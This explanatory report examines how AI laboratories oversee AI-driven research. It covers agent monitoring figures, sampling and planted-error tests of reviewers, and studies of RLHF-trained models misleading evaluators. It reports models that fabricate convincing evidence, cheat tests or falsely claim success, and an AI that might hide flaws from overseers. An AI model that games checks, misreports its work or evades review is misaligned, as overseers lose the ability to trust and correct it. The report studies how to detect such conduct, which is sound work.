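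Human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One response is to automate routine review and have people step in only for exceptions. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, places Anthropic at this stage on his scale of AI adoption, according to Bodkin and colleagues. If he is right, a low rate of human review at a laboratory might be deliberate, and its managers would need some other way to know whether anyone understands the code.

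### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how far AI has automated their research. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. "Leads" is AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

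Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people.

Those 50 transcripts are the closest thing in Anthropic's figures to a measure of how much people read. They are one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and a much smaller share of everything the agents did. The people who read them are looking for misbehaviour, not checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Anthropic's researchers presumably read many other transcripts while working, but the published figures don't include those.

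OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures activity in more detail. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. A researcher who did nothing but read would have an average of about 2.6 hours to review each agent-workday. That might be ample if the agent spent eight hours waiting for a model to train, but far too little if it wrote code all day.

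OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues consider this sort of figure the closest published proxy for understanding, but a researcher can intervene without reading the code, just because an output looks wrong. A falling intervention rate would also be hard to interpret, since the agents could have improved or people could have stopped checking.

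OpenAI also reports that its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they used to ask other teams for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI offers this as evidence that agents are good at troubleshooting. If agents are answering routine questions, everyone saves time, but fewer people may learn how the infrastructure works from the colleagues who built it.

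None of these figures measures understanding. Anthropic's 26% and 30,000 agents, and OpenAI's agent-workdays, could be the same whether staff could explain all of the agents' results or hardly any of them. OpenAI acknowledges that activity is easier to count than research progress and says its methods are preliminary. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

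Later disclosures have mostly concerned speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on unusually deep access to the company's data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff put little effort into them and individual gains do not necessarily speed up the whole company.

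Even with this assessment, outsiders have to rely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule on 30 November. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, so the rule does not slow the flow of alignment results that overseers have to read.

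### What a small sample can reveal

Suppose a laboratory has 20 researchers who can each spend 10 hours a week reading, and one output takes 4 hours to read in depth. Together they have 200 hours, enough for 50 outputs a week. If their agents produce 1,000 outputs a week, the researchers can read 5% of them in depth. If the agents' output doubles, that share falls to 2.5%.

To get back to 5%, the laboratory would need 20 more readers, 10 more hours a week from each existing reader, or half the reading time per output. Reading all of the original 1,000 outputs would take 400 people at 10 hours a week each. These figures assume that no two researchers read the same output, and any overlap would lower the share read.

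Whether 5% is enough depends partly on how the laboratory chooses what to read. A random sample allows it to estimate how good the rest is. If readers find serious flaws in 10 of 50 randomly chosen outputs, the best estimate for the whole is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of outputs read, so the estimate would be about as good if the agents had produced 2,000 outputs instead of 1,000. But if only one output contained a disastrous mistake, the chance that somebody would read it would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

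Bodkin and colleagues make a related calculation for their oral examinations, and it works equally well for reading. If a fraction p of all outputs is flawed, the chance of finding at least one flawed output in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a quarter of outputs are flawed, 9 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed output. The same chance takes 22 checks if 10% are flawed, and 45 if 5% are. The 50 readings in the example would therefore probably reveal a widespread problem within a week. If only 1% of outputs were flawed, those 50 readings would have about a 40% chance of finding one.

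Risk-based selection helps here. A laboratory can direct its readers to especially important or novel outputs, or to teams whose output has jumped while their review comments have nearly stopped. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 outputs are seriously flawed, and 15 of those are among 100 the laboratory has marked as risky. Fifty random readings would include one flawed output on average, while 50 readings from the risky group would include seven or eight.

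But results from the risky group can't be used to estimate the flaw rate among the other 900. Readers who never check those 900 also can't discover that they have misjudged where the risks are. An AI system that could predict what readers check could also hide a flaw among the 900. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some checks at random or spreading them across teams, and reporting those results separately from the risk-based ones.

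The laboratory in the example might read 40 outputs a week from the risky group and 10 chosen at random from the rest. It would still find about six of the flawed outputs each week. Ten random readings reveal little, but they add up to about 130 over three months. If 5% of the supposedly safe work were flawed, those 130 would almost certainly include a flawed output.

These calculations assume that people notice the flaw in every flawed output they read. When 5% of outputs are flawed, people who read 50 at random have a 92% chance of noticing at least one flaw, but the chance drops to 82% if they notice only two out of three.

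## Planted errors: what reviewers find and how well they judge their own checking

People can read a result in depth and still miss its errors. An experimenter who plants errors knows where they are and can count how many of them the reviewers report. This tests what Heidari and Mohseni call critical assessment.

### Flawed manuscripts at medical journals

Medical journals tested their reviewers this way in the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Godlee and colleagues were testing whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names or have to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference.

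Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial at the BMJ, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They altered three published papers so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. All three described trials of ways to organise clinical work, which reviewers from any specialty should be able to judge. Of 1,256 reviewers, 609 agreed to take part and received the first paper. One group then attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

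*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a further analysis of the trial, covers 607 reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual reviewers differed a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five major errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it found one at most.

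Training briefly helped reviewers find slightly more errors. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. On the third paper, the trained groups still found more, at 3.37 and 3.18 compared with 2.71, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' first scores. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

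Reviewers were better at deciding whether to reject the papers than these low detection rates suggest. Rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers, and most reviewers made it. Of those who later reviewed a second paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first, although they had found fewer than three of its nine major errors. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and some reviewers see no reason to keep looking after finding one. A reviewer who unknowingly took part in one of the BMJ's experiments wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them.

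The reviewers in these experiments saw only a manuscript. Overseers of AI research can often examine the code and records as well, but Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors could not tell flawed from sound AI safety research significantly better than chance.

The medical experiments are also limited because every manuscript in them was flawed. After training, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group. The training may have made reviewers better at recognising bad papers or just harsher. The trained reviewers did find more of the planted errors, but a reviewer who complains about everything will also mention more of them. Experiments would need to include some sound papers to separate the two explanations.

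### Hit rates and false alarm rates

Suppose a reviewer reads 40 papers on alignment experiments. An experimenter has planted one error in each of 20 papers and left the other 20 alone. The reviewer flags 12 papers as flawed and passes 28.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a planted error | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 3 | 17 | 20 |

The reviewer flags 9 of the 20 flawed papers, a hit rate of 0.45, and 3 of the 20 sound papers, a false alarm rate of 0.15. Each flawed paper contains only one error, so it no longer matters that reviewers stop looking after the first serious flaw.

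A second reviewer reads the same papers and flags 15 of the flawed ones and 8 of the sound ones. This reviewer's hit rate is much higher, at 0.75, but so is the false alarm rate, at 0.40. To compare them, one can use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The measure d′ is based on a model in which each paper strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and the reviewer flags every paper above some threshold of suspicion. These impressions form one bell curve for sound papers and another of the same width for flawed papers. The second curve lies further towards suspicion if the reviewer can tell flawed papers from sound ones. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on where the reviewer sets the threshold. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard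 bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers.

For the first reviewer, z(0.45) is about −0.13 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, so d′ is about 0.91. For the second, the two values are 0.67 and −0.25, and d′ is about 0.93. The two reviewers are almost equally good at telling flawed papers from sound ones, but the second objects more readily. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 could not tell them apart at all. If the model of two bell curves is right, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.91 who saw one flawed and one sound paper side by side would pick out the flawed one about 74% of the time.

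A laboratory would still want to know both rates, because the threshold affects how many papers are reread and how many flawed ones get through. The second reviewer sends back 23 papers for another look, compared with the first reviewer's 12, but lets through 5 flawed papers instead of 11. If the papers are safety assessments, the extra rereading is probably worth it.

### Confidence in the papers that pass

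An overseer who passes a flawed result does less damage by marking it as doubtful than by vouching for it. Calibration measures how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often they are right. Of the 28 papers that the first reviewer passed, 17 (61%) were sound. If the reviewer was 90% confident that each was sound, they were overconfident by 29 percentage points.

The Brier score measures the same judgements paper by paper. For each paper, take the probability the reviewer gave that it was sound, subtract 1 if it was sound or 0 if it was flawed, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, each of the 17 sound papers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 11 flawed ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score for the papers that passed is

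(17 × 0.01 + 11 × 0.81) / 28 ≈ 0.32.

A reviewer who knew nothing about these papers could have given each a 50% chance of being sound and scored 0.25, which is better than the actual score of 0.32. A reviewer who always said 61% would have scored about 0.24. The difference between 0.24 and 0.32 is the penalty for overconfidence, and it equals the square of the 29-point gap (0.29² ≈ 0.08).

A reviewer can be well calibrated without any skill at finding errors. Half of the 40 papers are flawed, so a reviewer who opens none of them and writes "50%" on each is perfectly calibrated. That reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 0, so a test should report sensitivity as well as calibration.

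Calibration also depends on what share of the papers are flawed. Suppose the first reviewer reads 1,000 results in ordinary work, and only 100 are flawed. With the same hit and false alarm rates, the reviewer passes 55 flawed results and 765 sound ones. About 93% of the passed results are sound, so 90% confidence is, if anything, slightly too low. Flags, however, become less trustworthy. In the test, 3 of 12 flags were false alarms, but in ordinary work 135 of 180 would be, or three in four.

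A reviewer who looked badly overconfident in the test may have been using a level of confidence that suits ordinary work, where fewer papers are flawed. An experimenter can tell reviewers how many of the papers are flawed, which is fair to them but gives them information they wouldn't have on the job. Alternatively, the experimenter can plant errors about as rarely as they occur naturally, if that rate is known, but this may require many more papers. If one paper in ten is flawed, a test with 20 flawed papers needs 200 papers.

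### How many papers a test needs

Even 40 papers give only a very rough estimate. The 95% interval for the hit rate, 9 out of 20, runs from about 26% to 66%. The interval is about 5% to 36% for the false alarm rate and roughly 0 to 1.8 for d′. The first reviewer might therefore be good at finding planted errors, or barely better than someone who flags papers at random. Ten times as many papers with the same rates would narrow the interval for d′ to about 0.6 to 1.2, but at five hours a paper, one person would need 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them.

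Scoring a team is more practical. Twenty people reading 20 papers each, and spending 100 hours each, also produce 400 judgements. The result is less precise than 400 independent judgements would be, because some people are better reviewers than others and some flaws are easier to find. It would show whether the team catches most flaws, but it would be poor evidence about any one member.

The journal studies tested hundreds of reviewers on very few papers. Godlee and colleagues used one manuscript with eight weaknesses, and Schroter and colleagues used three manuscripts. Their averages are precise for those errors, but a different set might have given quite different results. Biased randomisation was the error that reviewers found most often in all three BMJ papers. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers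 were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. The same reviewers would have scored much better on a test made up only of randomisation errors.

### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

A laboratory cares about planted errors only because it wants to know about natural ones. Error seeding uses the first to estimate the second. Suppose that in the same 40 papers the reviewer also found 12 natural errors that nobody had planted, and that other experts confirmed them. The reviewer caught 9 of the 20 planted errors, or 45%. If the reviewer caught the same share of the natural errors, then 12 is 45% of the total:

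12 / (9/20) ≈ 27.

The papers would have contained about 27 natural errors, and about 15 would still be there. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by releasing tagged fish and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

The estimate is no more precise than the hit rate. If the true hit rate were 66%, there would be about 18 natural errors, and if it were 26%, about 46. The estimate also assumes that natural and planted errors are equally hard to find. If the reviewer catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the same 12 discoveries imply about 53 errors, with 41 still hidden. There is reason to expect natural errors to be harder to find, because the people or agents who did the work have already missed them, whereas somebody was able to think of the planted ones. AI systems trained to win human approval may also leave errors that are harder to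 find than planted ones.

Reviewers may also stop after finding a certain number of errors, whatever the total. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies (statements that cannot all be true) in a clinical trial report, which means they found about two each. Godlee and colleagues' reviewers also found two errors out of eight, and those at the BMJ found two or three major errors out of nine. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but we would expect similar counts if people tend to report a few problems and then move on. In that case, a reviewer who reports two planted errors may never get to the natural ones, and seeding would reduce the number of natural errors found.

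*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, used a method close to error seeding, but with an AI checker instead of a human reviewer. The checker found 60% of 90 inserted errors, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in published papers. If it finds natural mistakes as readily as inserted ones, the papers contain about 1.7 real mistakes for every one it correctly identifies.

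Natural errors also complicate the false alarm rate. The 20 "sound" papers have no planted errors but may contain natural ones, so the reviewer who flagged three of them may have been right. Somebody has to check every apparent false alarm before counting it, or reviewers will score worse for finding real errors.

### Errors that take understanding to find

A high hit rate may reflect good proofreading rather than understanding. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, describes inserting an error that changes a reported speed-up in an abstract from 2.25 times to 2.5 times, while the results section still has the correct figure. A careful reader could find this without knowing what was sped up. Another error makes a paper state that its authors trained and evaluated a model on the same data, although the setup section describes separate sets.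 Training on the test data is a serious flaw, since the model may just have memorised the answers, but a reader can again find the error by noticing that two passages disagree.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, plant errors that are harder to find by proofreading. They take an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, write it up as a proposal of about 1,050 words and have an AI model make a small edit that damages the design. The median edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Each edit must change the experiment that somebody would run, and a reader must be able to detect the flaw from the proposal alone. They also discard pairs in which odd wording would reveal which version was edited. In about a fifth of the final items, the edit changes something else along with the factor the experiment is meant to test. For example, an edit to the sycophancy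 experiment described earlier could have only the retrained model told to keep its answers short. The proposal would still be consistent, so a reader would have to see that short answers leave less room for flattery.

*Tampered ML* tests AI models, which see the original and the edited proposal together and have to choose the sounder one. This format removes the problem of thresholds, because a harsh reviewer can't reject both, but the order of presentation can affect the choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order counted separately, but it got only 43% of the pairs right in both orders. An experimenter who gives such pairs to people would have to vary the order too. Overseers also rarely have a sound version of a doubtful result to compare it with, so their scores on pairs might overstate how well they judge research in practice.

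Human validators judged an estimated 86% of the items to be valid (95% interval 81–91%). Anyone who plants errors risks the same problem with the rest, because a change that looks harmful may leave an experiment just as good. If the same share applied to the example with 40 papers, about 3 of the 20 planted errors would not be errors. A reviewer who rightly passed those three papers and caught 9 of the other 17 would have a true hit rate of 0.53 instead of 0.45. Independent experts should therefore check the planted errors before anyone uses them to judge a reviewer.

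Omissions may be an especially good test of a reviewer's understanding. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness, but omissions are hard to find because a reader has to know what ought to be there. In the sycophancy example, an experimenter could delete the figures for average answer length. A reviewer who asked for them would have shown a better grasp of the experiment than one who spotted a wrong percentage.

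The subtlety of the errors also affects the score. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which grades its inserted errors by severity, three of the strongest AI reviewers caught 57–73% of the subtle ones, and one of them caught 81% of all the errors in machine-learning papers. A laboratory could raise its hit rate just by planting more blatant errors. It should report results separately for each level of severity, and keep the mix of severities the same if it wants to compare results over time.

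Another partial remedy is to ask reviewers to explain each flaw they report, and to count a flag as a hit only if the reviewer says what is wrong and why it weakens the conclusion. This matters most when reviewers judge a whole paper, because they can flag a flawed paper for the wrong reason. Suppose the first reviewer flagged 9 of the 20 flawed papers, but in three cases complained about something harmless and never mentioned the planted error. Requiring explanations would lower the hit rate from 9/20 (0.45) to 6/20 (0.30).

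Someone then has to grade the explanations, which seems manageable. In the BMJ trial, two researchers separately counted the major errors that each review reported, and their counts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ebadian and colleagues used an AI judge to compare the tested models' reasons with a hidden description of the flaw. They did this only for pairs that a model got right in one order but not the other, where a lucky guess is most likely. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the reasons identified the flaw.

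Asking reviewers to explain the errors they find only partly tests their understanding. An experienced reviewer can recognise a common flaw, such as training on the test data, and give the textbook explanation without understanding the rest of the study. Conversely, someone who understands a method well enough to improve it may overlook a wrong number in a table. Planted errors also can't show whether a reviewer who correctly passes a sound paper knows why its result holds.

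### Planting errors in a working laboratory

Reviewers who know they are being tested may behave differently. In the BMJ trial, they knew the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that this could have made them work harder because someone was watching, or less hard because nothing depended on the result. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the manuscripts came from published papers. A few of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder for errors.

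Godlee and colleagues gave two groups of reviewers the same instructions, except that only one group knew it was in a study. Performance did not differ significantly between any of the study's groups. This is some evidence that knowing about the study doesn't change the results much, though reviewers whose jobs depended on the score might react more strongly.

A laboratory could tell its staff that it plants errors without telling them when. In the earlier example, researchers read 50 outputs a week in depth. Planting an error in one of those outputs each week would use only 2% of their reading time, and staff would have little reason to treat any particular output as a test. Collecting 20 planted errors would take 20 weeks. The experimenter would also have to change every copy that the reviewer can open, including the code and the logs, or the reviewer could find the error by comparing two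 files.

The laboratory must also decide whether reviewers may use AI. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted in scientific papers, is meant to help AI models point human reviewers to possible mistakes. If reviewers normally have such help, a test that allows it gives the best estimate of how many errors get through. But the score then measures the person and the AI together. A reviewer who forwards the AI's list of errors could have an excellent hit rate without understanding anything, so a test of comprehension should at least include a round without AI.

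Finally, the laboratory has to remove the planted errors. It can't leave this to its reviewers, who would miss 11 of every 20 at a hit rate of 0.45. Removal is more urgent in a working laboratory than in the journal experiments, because agents may build on a result within hours. In Anthropic's April study, the agents shared their findings on a forum, where a planted falsehood could have spread to all nine. It is safer to plant errors only in copies, hold back the original until the review is over, and keep a full list of the changes for somebody outside the review team to check.

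## When AI is trained for approval: errors that evaluators miss

Errors that AI agents make in their research may be harder to find than planted ones, because developers often train AI systems to win people's approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, this training does nothing to discourage it and may reward whatever makes it hard to see.

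### An experiment on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's outputs. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

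Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

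For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

After training, people approved the outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

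| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the evaluators' hit rate, which fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30%, and from 70% to 52%. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

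Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's training as before it. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the kind of error they faced had changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

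Evaluators also became certain of more wrong answers on the question task. This suggests worse calibration, but Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities, because their payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

### What later work changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this experiment, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

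In a replication using the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model that could read them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and the passages cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile.

However, Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming setting, where the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original authors say that cutting text is common in training software, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people without time to check long documents.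 Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It matters much less for the finding that evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers even though they could consult the passages. The experiment is still good evidence that reviewers can catch far fewer errors when a model has trained against a judge that can't check the facts. An agent whose reward depends on people reading its summaries would be in a similar position to that model. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, were competing for benchmark scores.

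Researchers still build on the result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls it the closest earlier finding to its own subject. An invented citation makes an answer look well sourced. Raters would have to look it up to notice that it is fake, and they rarely take the time.

### Why errors in AI research might be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues extend this worry to whole programmes of automated alignment research. They are most concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though it is difficult to define exactly what makes a picture show one. Deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model in the real world is much harder. If reviewers' mistakes tend to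 go in the same direction, adding more reviewers won't cancel them out.

They give four main reasons why errors in AI research may escape reviewers more often than errors in human research:

- *Optimisation pressure:* training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- *Alien mistakes:* agents make errors that people wouldn't make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
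- *Arguments beyond human evaluation:* an alignment method for a very advanced system may rest on concepts that people can't follow.
- *Correlated outputs:* agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

Their introduction adds a fifth reason, the volume of research, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to see how results depend on each other. The evidence for the steps of the argument varies widely.

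| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People judge some research questions badly | Historical cases, such as physicists' long belief in an ether that carried light |
| Current AI systems make errors and misreport their work | Measurements: on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples |
| Training for approval hides errors from reviewers | Argument, with some support from the disputed 2024 experiment |
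| Agents make mistakes that people don't expect | Argument and a hypothetical example |
| Some alignment arguments will be beyond people | Argument about future systems |
| AI outputs share more errors than human ones | Argument from shared weights and training, without an estimate of the effect |
| Reviewed AI research contains more errors than comparable human research | A possible consequence of the steps above, not a measurement |

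Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. Human researchers also write to persuade referees, so human and AI papers differ in the degree of optimisation pressure behind them. A direct test would give the same reviewers comparable human and AI papers, use a much slower check to find the natural errors in both, and compare the share of errors the reviewers caught in each. Until someone runs this test, the argument is a good reason to distrust a reassuring score, but how much to discount the score is unknown.

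### How shared errors make a safety assessment overconfident

Correlated errors matter even when every paper honestly states its uncertainty. In the earlier example, ten papers each report that a new model passed a test for scheming. Suppose the overseers initially think the model has a 20% chance of being a schemer. Each test relies on a theory of how models behave. If the theory is right, a scheming model is half as likely to pass as an honest one. If it is wrong, both are equally likely to pass. The overseers give each theory a 10% chance of being wrong.

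A pass on one test multiplies the odds of scheming by

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated theories, the overseers can multiply the odds by 0.55 ten times. The odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 1,600, and the chance of scheming is about 0.06%. If all ten papers rely on the same theory, the right factor is instead

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, or roughly 40 times as high. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because they can't reduce the 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

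Reading fewer, better-chosen papers would help overseers, but if an agent chooses the papers, overseers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest researching another option, in which an agent produces a small set of new results meant to capture what the whole collection shows. A second agent tries to predict the collection's conclusions from the small set, and the accuracy of its predictions is the score. People would have less to read and fewer dependencies to trace, though they would still have to judge whether the underlying assumptions are sound.

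### How much planted errors overstate protection

The errors that matter most to an overseer are those that survive earlier checks, and they are harder to find because more of them are subtle. Suppose a set of drafts contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer catches 45% of all errors, and 45 of the 55 that remain are subtle.

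The first reviewer removes 40 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, leaving 10 obvious and 45 subtle. A second reviewer of equal skill would catch 8 of the obvious ones and 4 or 5 of the subtle ones, which is 23% of the 55 that remain. If an experimenter planted new errors in the original mix, half obvious and half subtle, the second reviewer would catch 45% of them. Nobody tried to hide the surviving natural errors, but they are about half as likely to be caught as the planted ones.

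Training for approval could make this worse. A filter only removes obvious errors, but a model in training could learn to replace them with subtle ones.

Error seeding, which uses planted errors to estimate how many natural ones there are, needs a correction for this:

natural errors = natural errors found / (hit rate on planted errors × relative detectability).

In the earlier example, the estimate rose from 27 natural errors to 53 when natural errors were half as detectable as planted ones. In the 2024 experiment, evaluators were between 0.56 and 0.74 times as likely to catch a wrong output after the model was trained for approval as before. Applying those ratios to the earlier example would give between 36 and 48 natural errors, though the ratios come from small models and a disputed training method.

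A reviewer with a hit rate of 45% lets 55 of 100 flawed results through. If the errors were half as detectable, the same reviewer would let 77 or 78 through, and the reviewer's score on planted errors would not show the difference.

Planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. People found these harder to catch than a set of natural bugs, and the inserted bugs were more severe on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that a human rater had already caught, so the comparison is weak evidence about bugs that raters missed. The paper's AI critic also identified hundreds of errors that raters had missed in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

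A laboratory could use such surviving errors to make its tests more realistic. It could thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved results, have experts confirm any errors, and give the uncorrected results to reviewers who haven't seen them. It could also make its planted errors harder to find. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same screening would work with a human reviewer. In the example with 100 errors, planting only those that one reviewer had missed would lower the next reviewer's score from 45% to a more realistic 23%. Bowkis and colleagues propose going further by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI assistance.

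### Can AI critiques close the gap?

AI can also help reviewers find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and others looked for faults in them. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques written by a model. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of the criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone, 71% with help), so reviewers weren't just complaining more. The model also helped with summaries written by a model, where the errors were not deliberate. Reviewers found faults in 54% of these without help and 78% with it.

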